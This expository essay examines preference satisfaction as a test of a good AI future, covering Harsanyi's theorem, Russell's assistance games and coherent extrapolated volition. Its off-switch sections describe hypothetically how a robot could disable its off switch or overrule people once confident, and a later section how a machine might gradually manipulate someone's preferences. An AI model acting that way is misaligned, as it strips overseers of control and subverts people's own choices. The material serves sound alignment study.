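# Preference satisfaction as a test of a good long-run future with AI

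## Judging a future by whether people get what they want

Preference satisfaction is one of the main measures that philosophers and economists use to judge how well a person's life is going and whether one state of society is better than another. A preference is a person's ranking of one state of affairs above another, and it is satisfied when the preferred state is the actual one. Most of what follows also holds for desires, which are wants for a single thing. The preference test applies this measure to the long-run future of a world with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Under this test, a future is good to the degree that it satisfies the preferences of the people counted. These may be only the living, or may also include the dead, those not yet born, or minds that run on computers.

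Satisfying a preference in this sense does not require feeling satisfied. As Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), a desire is fulfilled if the desired state of affairs occurs, whatever the person feels. In the standard example, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, which fulfills Parfit's desire, but the two never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. Conversely, a man whose wife deceives him may feel entirely content although something he strongly wants to be true is false. A future could therefore score high on the preference test even if nobody in it felt especially happy, or low even if everybody did.

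### Three accounts of a good life

Well-being is what is ultimately good for the person living the life. Philosophers usually sort theories of it into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* compares. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that goods such as knowledge or friendship benefit a person for reasons other than her pleasure or desires. People often call a life rich in such goods, including health and agency, a flourishing one. The preference test extends the desire theory from one life to a whole future.

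Part of the case for desire theories comes from a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974. He imagined a machine that can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing that you are in it. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, and a hedonist has trouble explaining why they should refuse. A desire theorist can easily answer that you wanted to write a great novel, not just to have the experience of writing one, and on the machine there is no novel. Hedonists can reply that this distrust of the machine is a useful habit rather than an insight, because people get more pleasure when they pursue things other than pleasure for their own sake.

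Economists came to the same view for a different reason. Pleasure is hard to measure, while choices can be observed. In 1920 A.C. Pigou still took welfare to consist of states of consciousness, but he proposed to measure them indirectly, through people's desires and how much money they would pay. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and took welfare to be preference satisfaction itself. One of them, John Harsanyi, wrote, in a passage Heathwood quotes, that in deciding what is good for someone "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

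Critics of desire theories point to people with odd wants. John Rawls imagined a gifted person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass on well-trimmed lawns. If she knows all her options and still wants this, a desire theorist has to say that counting grass is the best life for her, and some do. The example raises the question of whether wanting something makes it good for us or we want it because we think it is good. Aristotle held the second view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with him. Heathwood answers that nearly everyone wants knowledge and friendship, which would explain why they look like objective goods, and that for the rare person with no interest in them it is at least as plausible that they do her no good. The dispute matters a good deal for the preference test, because if wanting something makes it good for a person, changing her wants changes what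 is good for her. If her wants are only evidence of what is good for her, changing them makes that evidence unreliable but does not change what is good for her.

### Kinds of preference

Anyone who applies the test has to say which preferences count. Revealed preferences are those an observer infers from choices, and stated preferences are those people report in a survey or at the ballot box. Both are observable but can mislead. A person who reaches for another cigarette may wish she did not want it, and Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, points out that a person's report of what he wants may reflect confusion, convention or poor introspection. Welfare economists have long disagreed about whether to infer preferences from choices or look for latent preferences behind them. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, argues that neither approach has given policymakers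 a proper guide, and attributes the deadlock to a failure to separate two senses of "preference".

The usual repair is to use informed preferences, the ones a person would have with full relevant information and sound reasoning. Heathwood's example is a slice of cherry pie that he badly wants, not knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If he knew, he would probably stop wanting it. But James Griffin observed that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated everything there is to want, yet giving it to him now, with his untrained palate, would not benefit him. A common answer is to ask what the fully informed Griffin would want for the actual, caviar-averse Griffin. However, the informed Griffin might despise his ignorant counterpart and wish him ill. Requiring the informed Griffin to wish him well makes the account circular, because it then defines what is good for Griffin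 as what someone who wants what is good for Griffin would want.

Heathwood prefers to count people's actual desires without correcting them. On his view, eating the pie is good in that it satisfies one desire, but bad overall because the illness frustrates many others. This handles the allergy case without guessing what an idealised person would want. It helps less with someone whose mistaken desires never conflict with her other desires.

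Some preferences concern a person's own life, and others concern the world at large, like Parfit's wish that the stranger recover or a conservationist's wish for a wilderness that nobody will ever visit. Many people find it absurd that the stranger's recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. The philosopher Mark Overvold therefore proposed counting only desires for things that could not happen unless the person existed. This excludes Parfit's wish, but it also excludes a football supporter's desire that her team win, which can matter to her as much as anything in her own life. Another proposal is to count only satisfactions that the person is aware of, but this implies that an undiscovered affair does no harm to the deceived spouse.

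Whether the test counts only preferences about one's own life matters little for ordinary policy but a great deal for the long-run future. Most of what people now want for the distant future concerns a world they will not live to see, so restricting the test this way would exclude nearly all of it.

### From one person's score to a society's

A future contains many people who want different things, so the test needs a rule of aggregation, meaning a way to combine their preferences into one ranking of outcomes. The best-known rule is a weighted sum:

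W = Σ wᵢuᵢ

The utility uᵢ measures how well an outcome satisfies person i's preferences, wᵢ is person i's weight, and W is the score of the whole society. For example, three people with equal weights might face two possible futures.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Future B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

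By the sum, A is better. By a rule that favours the worst-off person, B is better, and by a wide margin. The sum's verdict is also fragile: raise Person 3's weight from 1 to anything above 1.2 and B comes out ahead. (The table assumes that 0.9 stands for the same strength of preference in each person, which is a large assumption.)

Why add at all? For a long time utilitarians had no real argument for it. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, supplied one by looking at choices under risk. The utilities in his theorem come from gambles. Set a person's best outcome at 1 and her worst at 0. If she is indifferent between future A for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of her best outcome and a 10% chance of her worst, then A has a utility of 0.9 for her. Such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences obey the axioms of expected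 utility theory. In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use, there are four of these:

- Completeness: she can compare any two prospects.
- Transitivity: if she ranks one prospect at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, she ranks the first at least as high as the third.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of some third prospect into two prospects does not change which of them she prefers.
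- Continuity: no prospect is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it always outweighs everything else.

Harsanyi assumed that each individual's preferences obey such axioms and that the social ranking, by which he meant one person's value judgments about social welfare, obeys them too. He also assumed that if every individual is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent as well. From these assumptions he proved that social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Mongin (1994) writes the result as u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b, where the constant b doesn't affect any comparison.

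Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Suppose an outcome gives Ann something worth a to her and Bob something worth s to him. Let x be its social value, on a scale from 0, where both get their worst outcome, to 1, where both get their best. Now compare two coin flips. On the first, heads gives both of them these things and tails gives both their worst outcome. On the second, heads gives Ann her thing and Bob his worst outcome, and tails gives Bob his thing and Ann her worst outcome. Each person faces the same even chance on either flip, so by the rule about indifference the two flips are equally good. The first is worth ½x. On the second, one person is always at their worst, so the social ranking follows the other's preferences alone. Ann's thing therefore contributes w × a and Bob's contributes v × s, where w and v are fixed weights. This makes the second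 flip worth ½(wa + vs), so x = wa + vs. The proof assumes that Ann's and Bob's outcomes can combine freely.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi noted that they could even be negative if indifference is the only condition. A stronger condition, the Pareto principle, rules out negative weights. It requires that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall.

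By the same reasoning, siding with the worst off can mean overruling a unanimous preference. If a lottery gives each of the three people a one-in-three chance of taking the bad place in future A, everyone's expected utility is about 0.63. That is above the 0.6 that B guarantees, so all three prefer the lottery. But someone will still end up at 0.1, so a rule that ranks futures only by their lowest final score puts B first. Some philosophers accept overruling everyone in such cases, and keep the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but reject it when they are risky. One motive for this, which Greaves mentions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, is the belief that equality of well-being is valuable in itself.

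The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that Harsanyi's utilities may not measure well-being. Suppose the numbers in the table are amounts of well-being, and utility is the square root of well-being. The utilities then add up to about 2.21 for A and 2.32 for B, so society ranks B higher while still adding utilities as the theorem requires. Greaves replies that before decision theory the word "well-being" did not refer to a definite quantity, so Harsanyi was entitled to use gambles to set its scale. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She may be right about the word, but utilities taken from gambles mix how much a person wants something with how cautious that person is. A cautious person will therefore give a middling future a higher number than a bold person who likes it just as much.

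### The appeal for AI, and three questions

A very capable AI system has to pursue something, and if its designer gives it a list of objective goods, it will impose one ideal of life on everyone it can reach. The preference test seems to avoid this. A monk can fast and a gambler can gamble, to the extent that their ways of life can coexist. Tomasik calls the underlying idea "basically the Golden Rule", since he would want his own preferences satisfied rather than always to be made happier, and so he treats others the same way. He adds that a system maximising happiness might force dissenters into pleasure chambers, which is less likely if their refusal counts.

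The test is only partly neutral. Tomasik grants that it can require a person to act against her own wishes when that better satisfies the wishes of others. It also takes value judgments to decide how to weight people's preferences, whether to add them up or apply a rule for the worst off, and how to turn actual preferences into informed ones. Harsanyi allowed that his theorem could be read as being about the preferences people *ought* to have, but conceded that it would then lose most of its individualism. It therefore makes sense to ask the same three questions of every proposal that relies on the test.

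Judging a future by whether preferences are satisfied requires deciding whose preferences count. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population, so it doesn't help with decisions that determine who will exist. It is also not obvious which beings have preferences. Tomasik counts a mouse in pain, although it cannot put its wish into words, and would give even a thermostat an extremely tiny weight.

Judging a future by whether people get what they want requires deciding whether to go by what they choose, what they say they want, or what they would want if they knew more. It also requires deciding whether to include what they want for the world or only what they want for their own lives.

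The test also depends on when a want is held. Heathwood describes someone who has wanted for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but is strongly averse to it when the day comes. Most people would let him stay on the ground, which suggests that past wants do not count, yet many people also honour the wishes of the dead. Wants that do not exist yet are harder still. Parfit imagines someone offering to inject you with an addictive drug that gives no pleasure, and to supply it free for life. Every morning you would have an extremely strong desire for the drug and satisfy it at once. You should accept if the test adds up satisfied desires over a lifetime, but you can refuse if it goes by which whole life you now prefer.

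## Russell's proposal that machines should realise human preferences

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed building AI systems whose aim is to give people what they prefer. He objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a person writes down an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. That works for chess, where the objective is easy to state. In the real world, people can rarely state what they want completely and correctly, and a capable machine will pursue the flawed objective anyway. It will also have a reason to stop anyone from interfering. In Russell's example, a machine told to fetch coffee can't do so if it has been switched off.

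In *Human Compatible* (2019) he therefore suggested three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

- A machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences.
- At the outset, the machine does not know what those preferences are.
- What people do is its ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preferences" and "behaviour" broadly. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he describes preferences as rankings of "lotteries over complete futures", so they can cover anything that ever happens, including events after the person's death. Behaviour includes choices, commands, requests and inaction, as well as the artefacts people make and the social structures they live in.

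### The assistance game

Russell and his colleagues turned the principles into a mathematical model called an assistance game. In the simplest version, one human and one robot both try to maximise the human's payoff, but only the human knows the payoff function.

The robot begins with a set of payoff functions the human might have and a probability for each. When the human acts, the robot raises the probability of the payoff functions under which that action makes sense. Say the robot starts out evenly split on whether Harriet prefers tea or coffee. It expects her to make tea 90% of the time if she prefers tea and 20% of the time if she prefers coffee. After seeing her make tea once, it should put the probability that she prefers tea at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. It then takes the action with the highest expected payoff given its new probabilities, and the cycle repeats. Harriet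 knows that the robot is learning from her, so she may also act to teach it.

The result depends heavily on the robot's assumptions about how people's actions relate to their preferences. Russell's example is a chess player who blunders and loses. A robot that assumed she was perfectly rational would conclude that she wanted to lose. The robot therefore needs a theory of human error to infer people's preferences from their behaviour.

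### Why an uncertain machine leaves its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose a robot called Robbie could clear out Harriet's attic. It estimates a 70% chance that this is worth +10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −10, because she may want to keep what is up there. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If Robbie waits and Harriet makes no mistakes, she will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Robbie therefore does better for Harriet by letting her switch it off, even though it estimates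 a 70% chance that the plan is good.

The table varies Robbie's confidence and the chance that Harriet gives the wrong answer.

| Robbie's confidence that the plan is good | Harriet's error rate | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 4 | 7 | Wait |
| 70% | 10% | 4 | 6 | Wait |
| 70% | 40% | 4 | 3 | Act |
| 95% | 10% | 9 | 8.5 | Act |
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 10 | Either |
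| 100% | 10% | 10 | 9 | Act |

For a human who makes no mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the incentive to wait, Δ, is never negative:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

Here U is the plan's value to the human. Δ is the smaller of two quantities, the expected benefit of the good plans she would allow and the expected harm of the bad plans she would stop. For the attic these are 7 and 3, so Δ is 3. Δ is above zero whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out good or bad.

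A robot that is certain of Harriet's preferences gains nothing by waiting, and loses by waiting if she sometimes errs. With the symmetrical payoffs in this example, Robbie stops deferring once Harriet's error rate exceeds its own chance of being wrong about the plan. Sometimes we would want a robot not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

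The incentive can also fail if the robot can get evidence from something other than the human's decision. It might then disable the switch, use that other evidence to learn what it needs to know, and decide for itself. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want cannot pick out plans worth proposing.

In this model, the robot defers to the human only as long as it has something to learn from them. A machine that knew our preferences very well, and knew how often we act against them, would overrule us whenever doing so better satisfied those preferences. By the preference test there is nothing wrong with this, unless people also prefer to stay in charge. If they do, that preference is part of the payoff, and the machine has to weigh it against everything else they want.

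### A rule for machines and a standard for futures

Russell's proposal is about what machines should pursue, while the preference test is about what makes a future good. A person can accept either without the other. An objective list theorist might want machines to follow preferences, to avoid imposing one list on everyone. Someone who accepts the preference test might want machines to follow fixed rules, if machines that tried to maximise everybody's satisfaction were likely to misjudge it.

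Russell's argument is mostly about entitlement and control. He says that people, unlike machines, are entitled to pursue their own objectives. He also resists the idea that the task is to put the right values into a machine. *Human-Compatible AI*, by the magazine editor Nathan Gardels, reports that Russell called Gardels's account of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend) a strawman. Russell's argument doesn't imply that people are better off whenever they get what they want.

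One of Russell's own worries shows how much the rule and the standard can differ. He imagines humanity as "a race of lotus eaters", growing feebler as machines take over the running of civilisation. Well-designed machines might stand back to keep people vigorous, but exertion is tiring, and people may short-sightedly build machines that are slightly too helpful. Each step gives people what they want at the time, yet Russell thinks we would now call the result undesirable. A defender of the preference test can agree with him if the test counts our present preferences about our descendants. If it counts only the descendants' own preferences, and they are content, the result passes the test.

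### Whose preferences count

Russell's principles mention only human preferences. In the comments on *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, a review of Russell's book, one reader calls this speciesist and asks why the preferences of animals or machines should not count. Another replies that we have to study human brains to learn what fairness and compassion require, but that these may well require us to count other species. Animals can still count indirectly in Russell's scheme, through the people who care about them.

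Russell comes closer to the issue when he discusses the utility monster, Robert Nozick's imaginary person who feels pleasure and pain so intensely that a utilitarian would give him everything. Russell doubts that we can dismiss the case as merely theoretical. He says that all humans are utility monsters compared with rats and bacteria, and that this is why public policy gives rats and bacteria little attention. The same reasoning would put us second to any being whose preferences were much stronger than ours.

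Adding up different people's preferences also requires a common scale, which behaviour alone does not supply. If Alice will give up one lollipop to avoid one pinprick, a lollipop might be worth +1 to her and a pinprick −1, or they might be worth +1000 and −1000. Russell is less pessimistic about this than the economists William Stanley Jevons and Kenneth Arrow, who thought it impossible or meaningless to compare the strength of different people's preferences. He suggests measuring brain responses, or using a currency that everyone has in similar amounts, such as minutes spent waiting in an airport. He suspects that people's scales differ, but not usually by very large factors. That seems plausible for humans, but it would be much harder to defend for minds built differently from ours.

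People who do not exist yet are harder to include, partly because decisions made now affect how many of them there will be. Russell describes a familiar problem with maximising total happiness. Replacing a population of very happy people with one twice as large, in which everyone is slightly less happy, raises the total. Repeating this often enough leads to the conclusion that the best future contains a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living, which Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. Russell offers no solution and suspects that some fundamental axioms are missing. He wants the problem solved before machines plan on our behalf, because a plan to deal with climate change, for example, might well include policies that reduce the population. His principles give a machine little help here, since unborn people have done nothing from which it could learn their preferences.

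Russell's proposal also faces a problem among people alive today. Harriet comes home hungry and asks her robot, Robbie, for dinner, but Robbie says it is leaving for Somalia, where people need help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build it. Russell concludes that robots will need some loyalty to their owners, perhaps in proportion to the price, or that society will have to compensate owners when their robots help others. Either way, a robot that people would buy gives more weight to some people's preferences than the preference test would.

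### Malice, envy and status

Some people want others to do badly. Russell represents this with a caring factor. Let *a* and *b* be Alice's and Bob's own well-being, leaving aside their feelings about each other. Alice's overall utility is *a* + C_AB × *b*, where C_AB measures how much she cares about Bob, and Bob's is *b* + C_BA × *a*. A robot that maximises the sum of their utilities is maximising

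(1 + C_BA) × *a* + (1 + C_AB) × *b*

Each person's well-being therefore counts for more when the other cares about them. If Bob is kind (C_BA = 0.5) and Alice is selfish (C_AB = 0), Alice's well-being gets a weight of 1.5 and Bob's gets 1. Russell admits this may look unfair to Bob, who ends up with less because he is nicer. But Bob does not mind in the model, and Russell points out that the result looks less odd if Alice is Bob's newborn daughter.

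If Alice is malicious, C_AB is negative. At −0.5, Bob's well-being counts for half as much as it would if she were merely selfish. At −2, its weight is −1, so the robot can raise the total by harming him. John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, wanted to exclude such preferences from the sum, and Russell thinks it reasonable for designers to put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice". A test amended in this way no longer depends only on what people want, because someone has to decide that certain wants don't deserve to be met.

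Envy and pride are more common than malice, and Russell thinks they cause much the same trouble. He retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a major flood. The farmer had lost his house, his fields, his animals and one of his children, but told Sachs he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost a wife and all his children. To model envy, suppose Bob loses half a point of utility for every point by which Alice's well-being exceeds his. His utility is then *b* − 0.5(*a* − *b*), which equals 1.5*b* − 0.5*a*. Alice's well-being lowers Bob's utility, as it would if he were malicious.

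Much of what people want also depends on having more than others, as with an Olympic medal or a prestigious address. Economists call these positional goods. More wealth cannot give everyone a higher rank, so even a very rich future would leave many of these preferences unsatisfied. Discounting such preferences is also difficult. If Alice's concern for Bob gives his wellbeing a weight of 0.5 and her envy subtracts 0.3, her behaviour reveals only the net weight of 0.2. To remove the envy and keep the concern, the machine would have to tell them apart, and Russell concedes that this may not be easy.

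### Preferences that change

Russell's first principle does not specify when a person must hold a preference for it to count. He asks whether a machine should act on the preferences she had in 2022, those she will have in 2035, or some average over time. He finds it hard to explain how it could be rational for her to change her preferences, since her future self would then be less likely to do what she wants now. Yet everyone has done so, because infants are not born with adult preferences.

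Suppose the machine uses Harriet's 2022 preferences. She probably does not want it to manipulate her, so it has some reason not to, but it will keep serving those preferences even after she has changed her mind for good reasons. If it uses her 2035 preferences instead, it can raise its score by influencing them. Russell worries that a machine might make many small changes to her surroundings that gradually shift her preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. He compares this to the way culture and propaganda lead people to accept existing power structures. Making the machine uncertain about Harriet's preferences does not prevent this, because it can still know that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Russell lists this among the open problems.

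### The critique in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*

Russell treats these as difficulties within a preference-based approach. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think the approach itself is mistaken. They call it "preferentist" and identify four theses behind it:

- People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
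- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- To align an AI system with one person is to have it maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- To align an AI system with many people is to have it maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

Their main objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. When Harriet chooses between two films, she judges each by standards such as humour and beauty, weighs those judgments against each other as best she can, and then decides. Her preference shows which film she ranked higher but not why. A machine given only her choice of the comedy could not determine whether she would enjoy a funny play or just wanted something short. Her reasons would matter most in a future with advanced AI, where many of the options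 would be new to everyone.

A preferentist could answer that humour and beauty are inputs to Harriet's utility function, each with its own weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that this assumes people can always trade one value off against another. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may think neither option is better without thinking they are equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher income in one country would settle the choice, but often it would not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences.

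These gaps violate completeness, one of the axioms that Harsanyi's theorem needs. Defenders of the axiom argue that anyone who violates it can be exploited. Suppose a woman cannot rank job A against job B, or job B against A-minus, which is job A with slightly lower pay. She might swap A for B and then B for A-minus, ending up with a worse version of the job she started with. Following work by Elliott Thornley and others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that she can avoid this by following the rule of never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. The rule works, so the threat of exploitation does not show that rational people must be able to rank everything.

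Gaps in preferences also create a problem for the off-switch game, which assumes that every plan has a positive, negative or zero value to the human. If she cannot compare a plan with doing nothing, it has no such value. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers humans who cannot compare some options, as well as humans with limited rationality. It keeps Russell's three principles but models the robot and the human as players in a signalling game, where one player's move gives the other information.

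As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should admit what it does not know about a person's values, help with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, let the person's values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. This proposal shares a good deal with Russell's, because the assistant is still uncertain about the person and still learns her preferences, but it does not treat satisfying them as its only objective.

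Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also have practical objections to maximising everyone's combined preferences. It would involve the same impossible calculations as central economic planning. The companies and governments likely to build such a system have no incentive to make it impartial, and a failed attempt could impose its creators' values on everyone else. If people cannot agree on standards, they can run separate systems wherever the effects on others are small. Where the effects are large, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can only hope that people will negotiate at least minimal safety rules. They argue, probably rightly, that this is still easier than agreeing on how to weigh everybody's preferences.

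### Whether agreed standards can judge a whole future

Standards for AI roles apply to how AI systems behave. Two futures could differ greatly even if every AI system kept to its agreed standards for a thousand years. People might have become curious, healthy and free in one, but in the other have drifted, through choices that every assistant properly respected, into something like Russell's race of lotus eaters. The standards cannot be used to rank one future above the other, because the systems behaved equally well in both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this limit deliberately. They consider it an advantage that their approach avoids "a universal account of what consequences are better or worse", since they do not expect people ever to agree on one.

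The preference test could therefore still be used to judge futures, even if they are right that no machine should try to maximise preference satisfaction. They themselves distinguish the procedure a system follows from the standard that makes outcomes right. However, their point about values that people cannot compare counts against the test. If many people cannot rank two futures, their preferences do not yield a total score for either. The test could still rank one future above another when everyone prefers it, but it would leave many other pairs unranked.

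One could also try to use Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach to judge whole futures, by calling a future acceptable if it came about under standards that nobody could reasonably reject. This test would not rank the acceptable futures. It would also have to cover unborn people, who cannot negotiate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for hypothetical agreement where there is no real agreement, but to know what future people would agree to, we would need to know something about what they will want or have reason to want.

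## Coherent extrapolated volition, or what people would want on reflection

Russell's machines learn what people want from how people behave. Fifteen years before Russell's book, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more ambitious proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He suggested that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want after a great deal more learning and thought. The proposal is usually called CEV.

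Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and knows that one of two boxes contains it. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for what Fred would choose if he knew better. To extrapolate it, an AI would model Fred's mind, change the model in certain ways and work out what Fred would then choose.

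Correcting a mistake about a box gives an ordinary informed preference. CEV makes larger changes to the modelled person:

- He knows more, including facts and whole subjects that the real Fred has never heard of.
- He thinks faster and better. Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana with ropes and sticks might prefer a much simpler plan after another week's thought.
- He is more the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says this is to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.
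- He has "grown up farther together" with everyone else. The AI models people arguing with and influencing one another, because nobody forms values alone in a padded cell.

The extrapolated wishes also apply to the procedure itself. If people would, on reflection, want different rules, or no such AI at all, the AI should rewrite itself or shut down.

### What happens when wishes differ

Yudkowsky uses three rough quantities to describe an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much the person contradicts himself, as when he would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to him today. At short distance he would readily agree after an explanation, at medium distance he would first need a long education, and at long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

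Wishes cohere when many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly disagree. A clear, strong preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel out a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about.

Where people's wishes diverge, the AI should leave their options open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account that Yudkowsky edited with others, gives the example of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. The AI would stop the machine because nearly everyone would want not to become paperclips, but it would not interfere with pizza toppings, since people would still disagree about those. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

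One alternative is to give each person what they would individually want on reflection. Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because a collective procedure could later lead to an individual one, but never the reverse. Any mistake in how the individual procedure divided people up would be permanent.

Yudkowsky expected a good deal of agreement. Many disputes rest on factual errors, and he thought that hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis pull in opposite directions, while Gandhi's love for everyone adds to other people's goodwill. This was a guess, and he worried that moral views might not converge. If only 20% of people cared about kindness, the rest might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He considered this a real possibility under CEV but refused to add a bill of rights, because if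 he wrote down ten rights he would expect to get at least three wrong. Instead he suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and approve or stop it, but not change it.

### Whom it counts

CEV starts from the people alive when the AI begins its work. The 2004 essay does not discuss whether to count the dead. Future people, who Yudkowsky thinks could number in the octillions, get no share of their own and depend on what the living would want for them. He thinks at least some of the key decisions rightly belong to the living, because the minds that come later will grow out of theirs.

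Arbital argues for starting with everyone now alive and leaving out the dead. The living are a simple group that people can settle on without much negotiation, and they include everyone who might support or obstruct the project. Arbital notes that the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, will not "rise from the grave and rebuke us" for leaving him out. If a large enough majority of the living would on reflection want to include him, the AI could do so.

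This is mainly an argument about avoiding conflict, and it doesn't explain all of the page's choices. Infants and uncontacted tribes can't obstruct the project either, yet they count. One reason given is that they will live in the future the AI shapes. That seems a better reason, but people not yet born will live in it too. A commenter on the page lists several rival groups, including everyone who has ever lived, and doubts that any of them is the obvious choice.

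Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, objects that CEV leaves out sentient animals and digital minds, and proposes a version that counts them. Arbital favors letting people who care about animals use their own share of influence to protect them. It warns that animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange, such as a wish to rule over other animals that are suffering.

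### Yudkowsky's later view

Yudkowsky wrote in the essay itself that it was already obsolete, though in a fairly narrow sense. He had been treating CEV both as a way of asking what people want and as a description of a nice place to live, and he came to think his rules about coherence belonged mostly to the description. If people had to compromise before they could change the rules, they might never be able to replace the programmers' first attempt.

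At the time of the Arbital page, he still regarded CEV as the ideal goal for an AI whose builders could reliably give it any goal they chose, but he no longer thought anyone should try it with their first advanced system. He thought that system should carry out some limited task, and that a project's members might be able to agree on CEV for their second.

### Different routes to different values

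A person's values may depend on the order in which she meets the arguments. Suppose Ana starts with a powerful case for putting family first, and judges everything she reads afterwards by it. If she had learned the same facts from the same books but started with the case for helping strangers, she might have ended up giving most of her money away. Stuart Armstrong, who has researched how to turn human values into goals for AI, mentions this effect in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). It is one of his reasons for thinking that no single method of combining a person's preferences is the correct one.

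Yudkowsky accepts that different possible versions of Fred would probably design different AIs. If reflection can lead to several stable and satisfactory end points, he is content with any of them. That may be reasonable for someone building an AI, but it is a problem for anyone trying to judge a future, because Ana now has two equally well-informed rankings. A cautious rule would be to call one future better for her only when both rankings agree, but each additional route of reflection can only reduce the number of futures this rule can compare.

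### Whether a better self can speak for you

In the 1990s the philosophers Connie Rosati and David Sobel criticised theories that define a person's good by her informed preferences. They doubted that a fully informed version of a person has the authority to judge what is good for the actual one. To know what every possible life is like, she would have to change so much that the actual person might have no reason to accept her judgment.

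A commenter on Arbital describes one of Sobel's objections, in which the ideal self finds the actual person's life so poor by comparison that she recommends death. The commenter suggests giving the ideal self only knowledge and skills that the actual person could acquire with enough time and resources. The ideal self would then see the actual person as misinformed rather than hopeless, and could tell her how to improve her life. This may deal with the ideal self's contempt, but she could still be very different from the actual person. A devout woman could in principle learn things that would end her faith, and she might not want someone without that faith to decide what is good for her.

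Yudkowsky answers that we should trust our distant selves less, especially when they recommend something new. He imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That chance might not justify filling our lives with cheesecake, but it would probably justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

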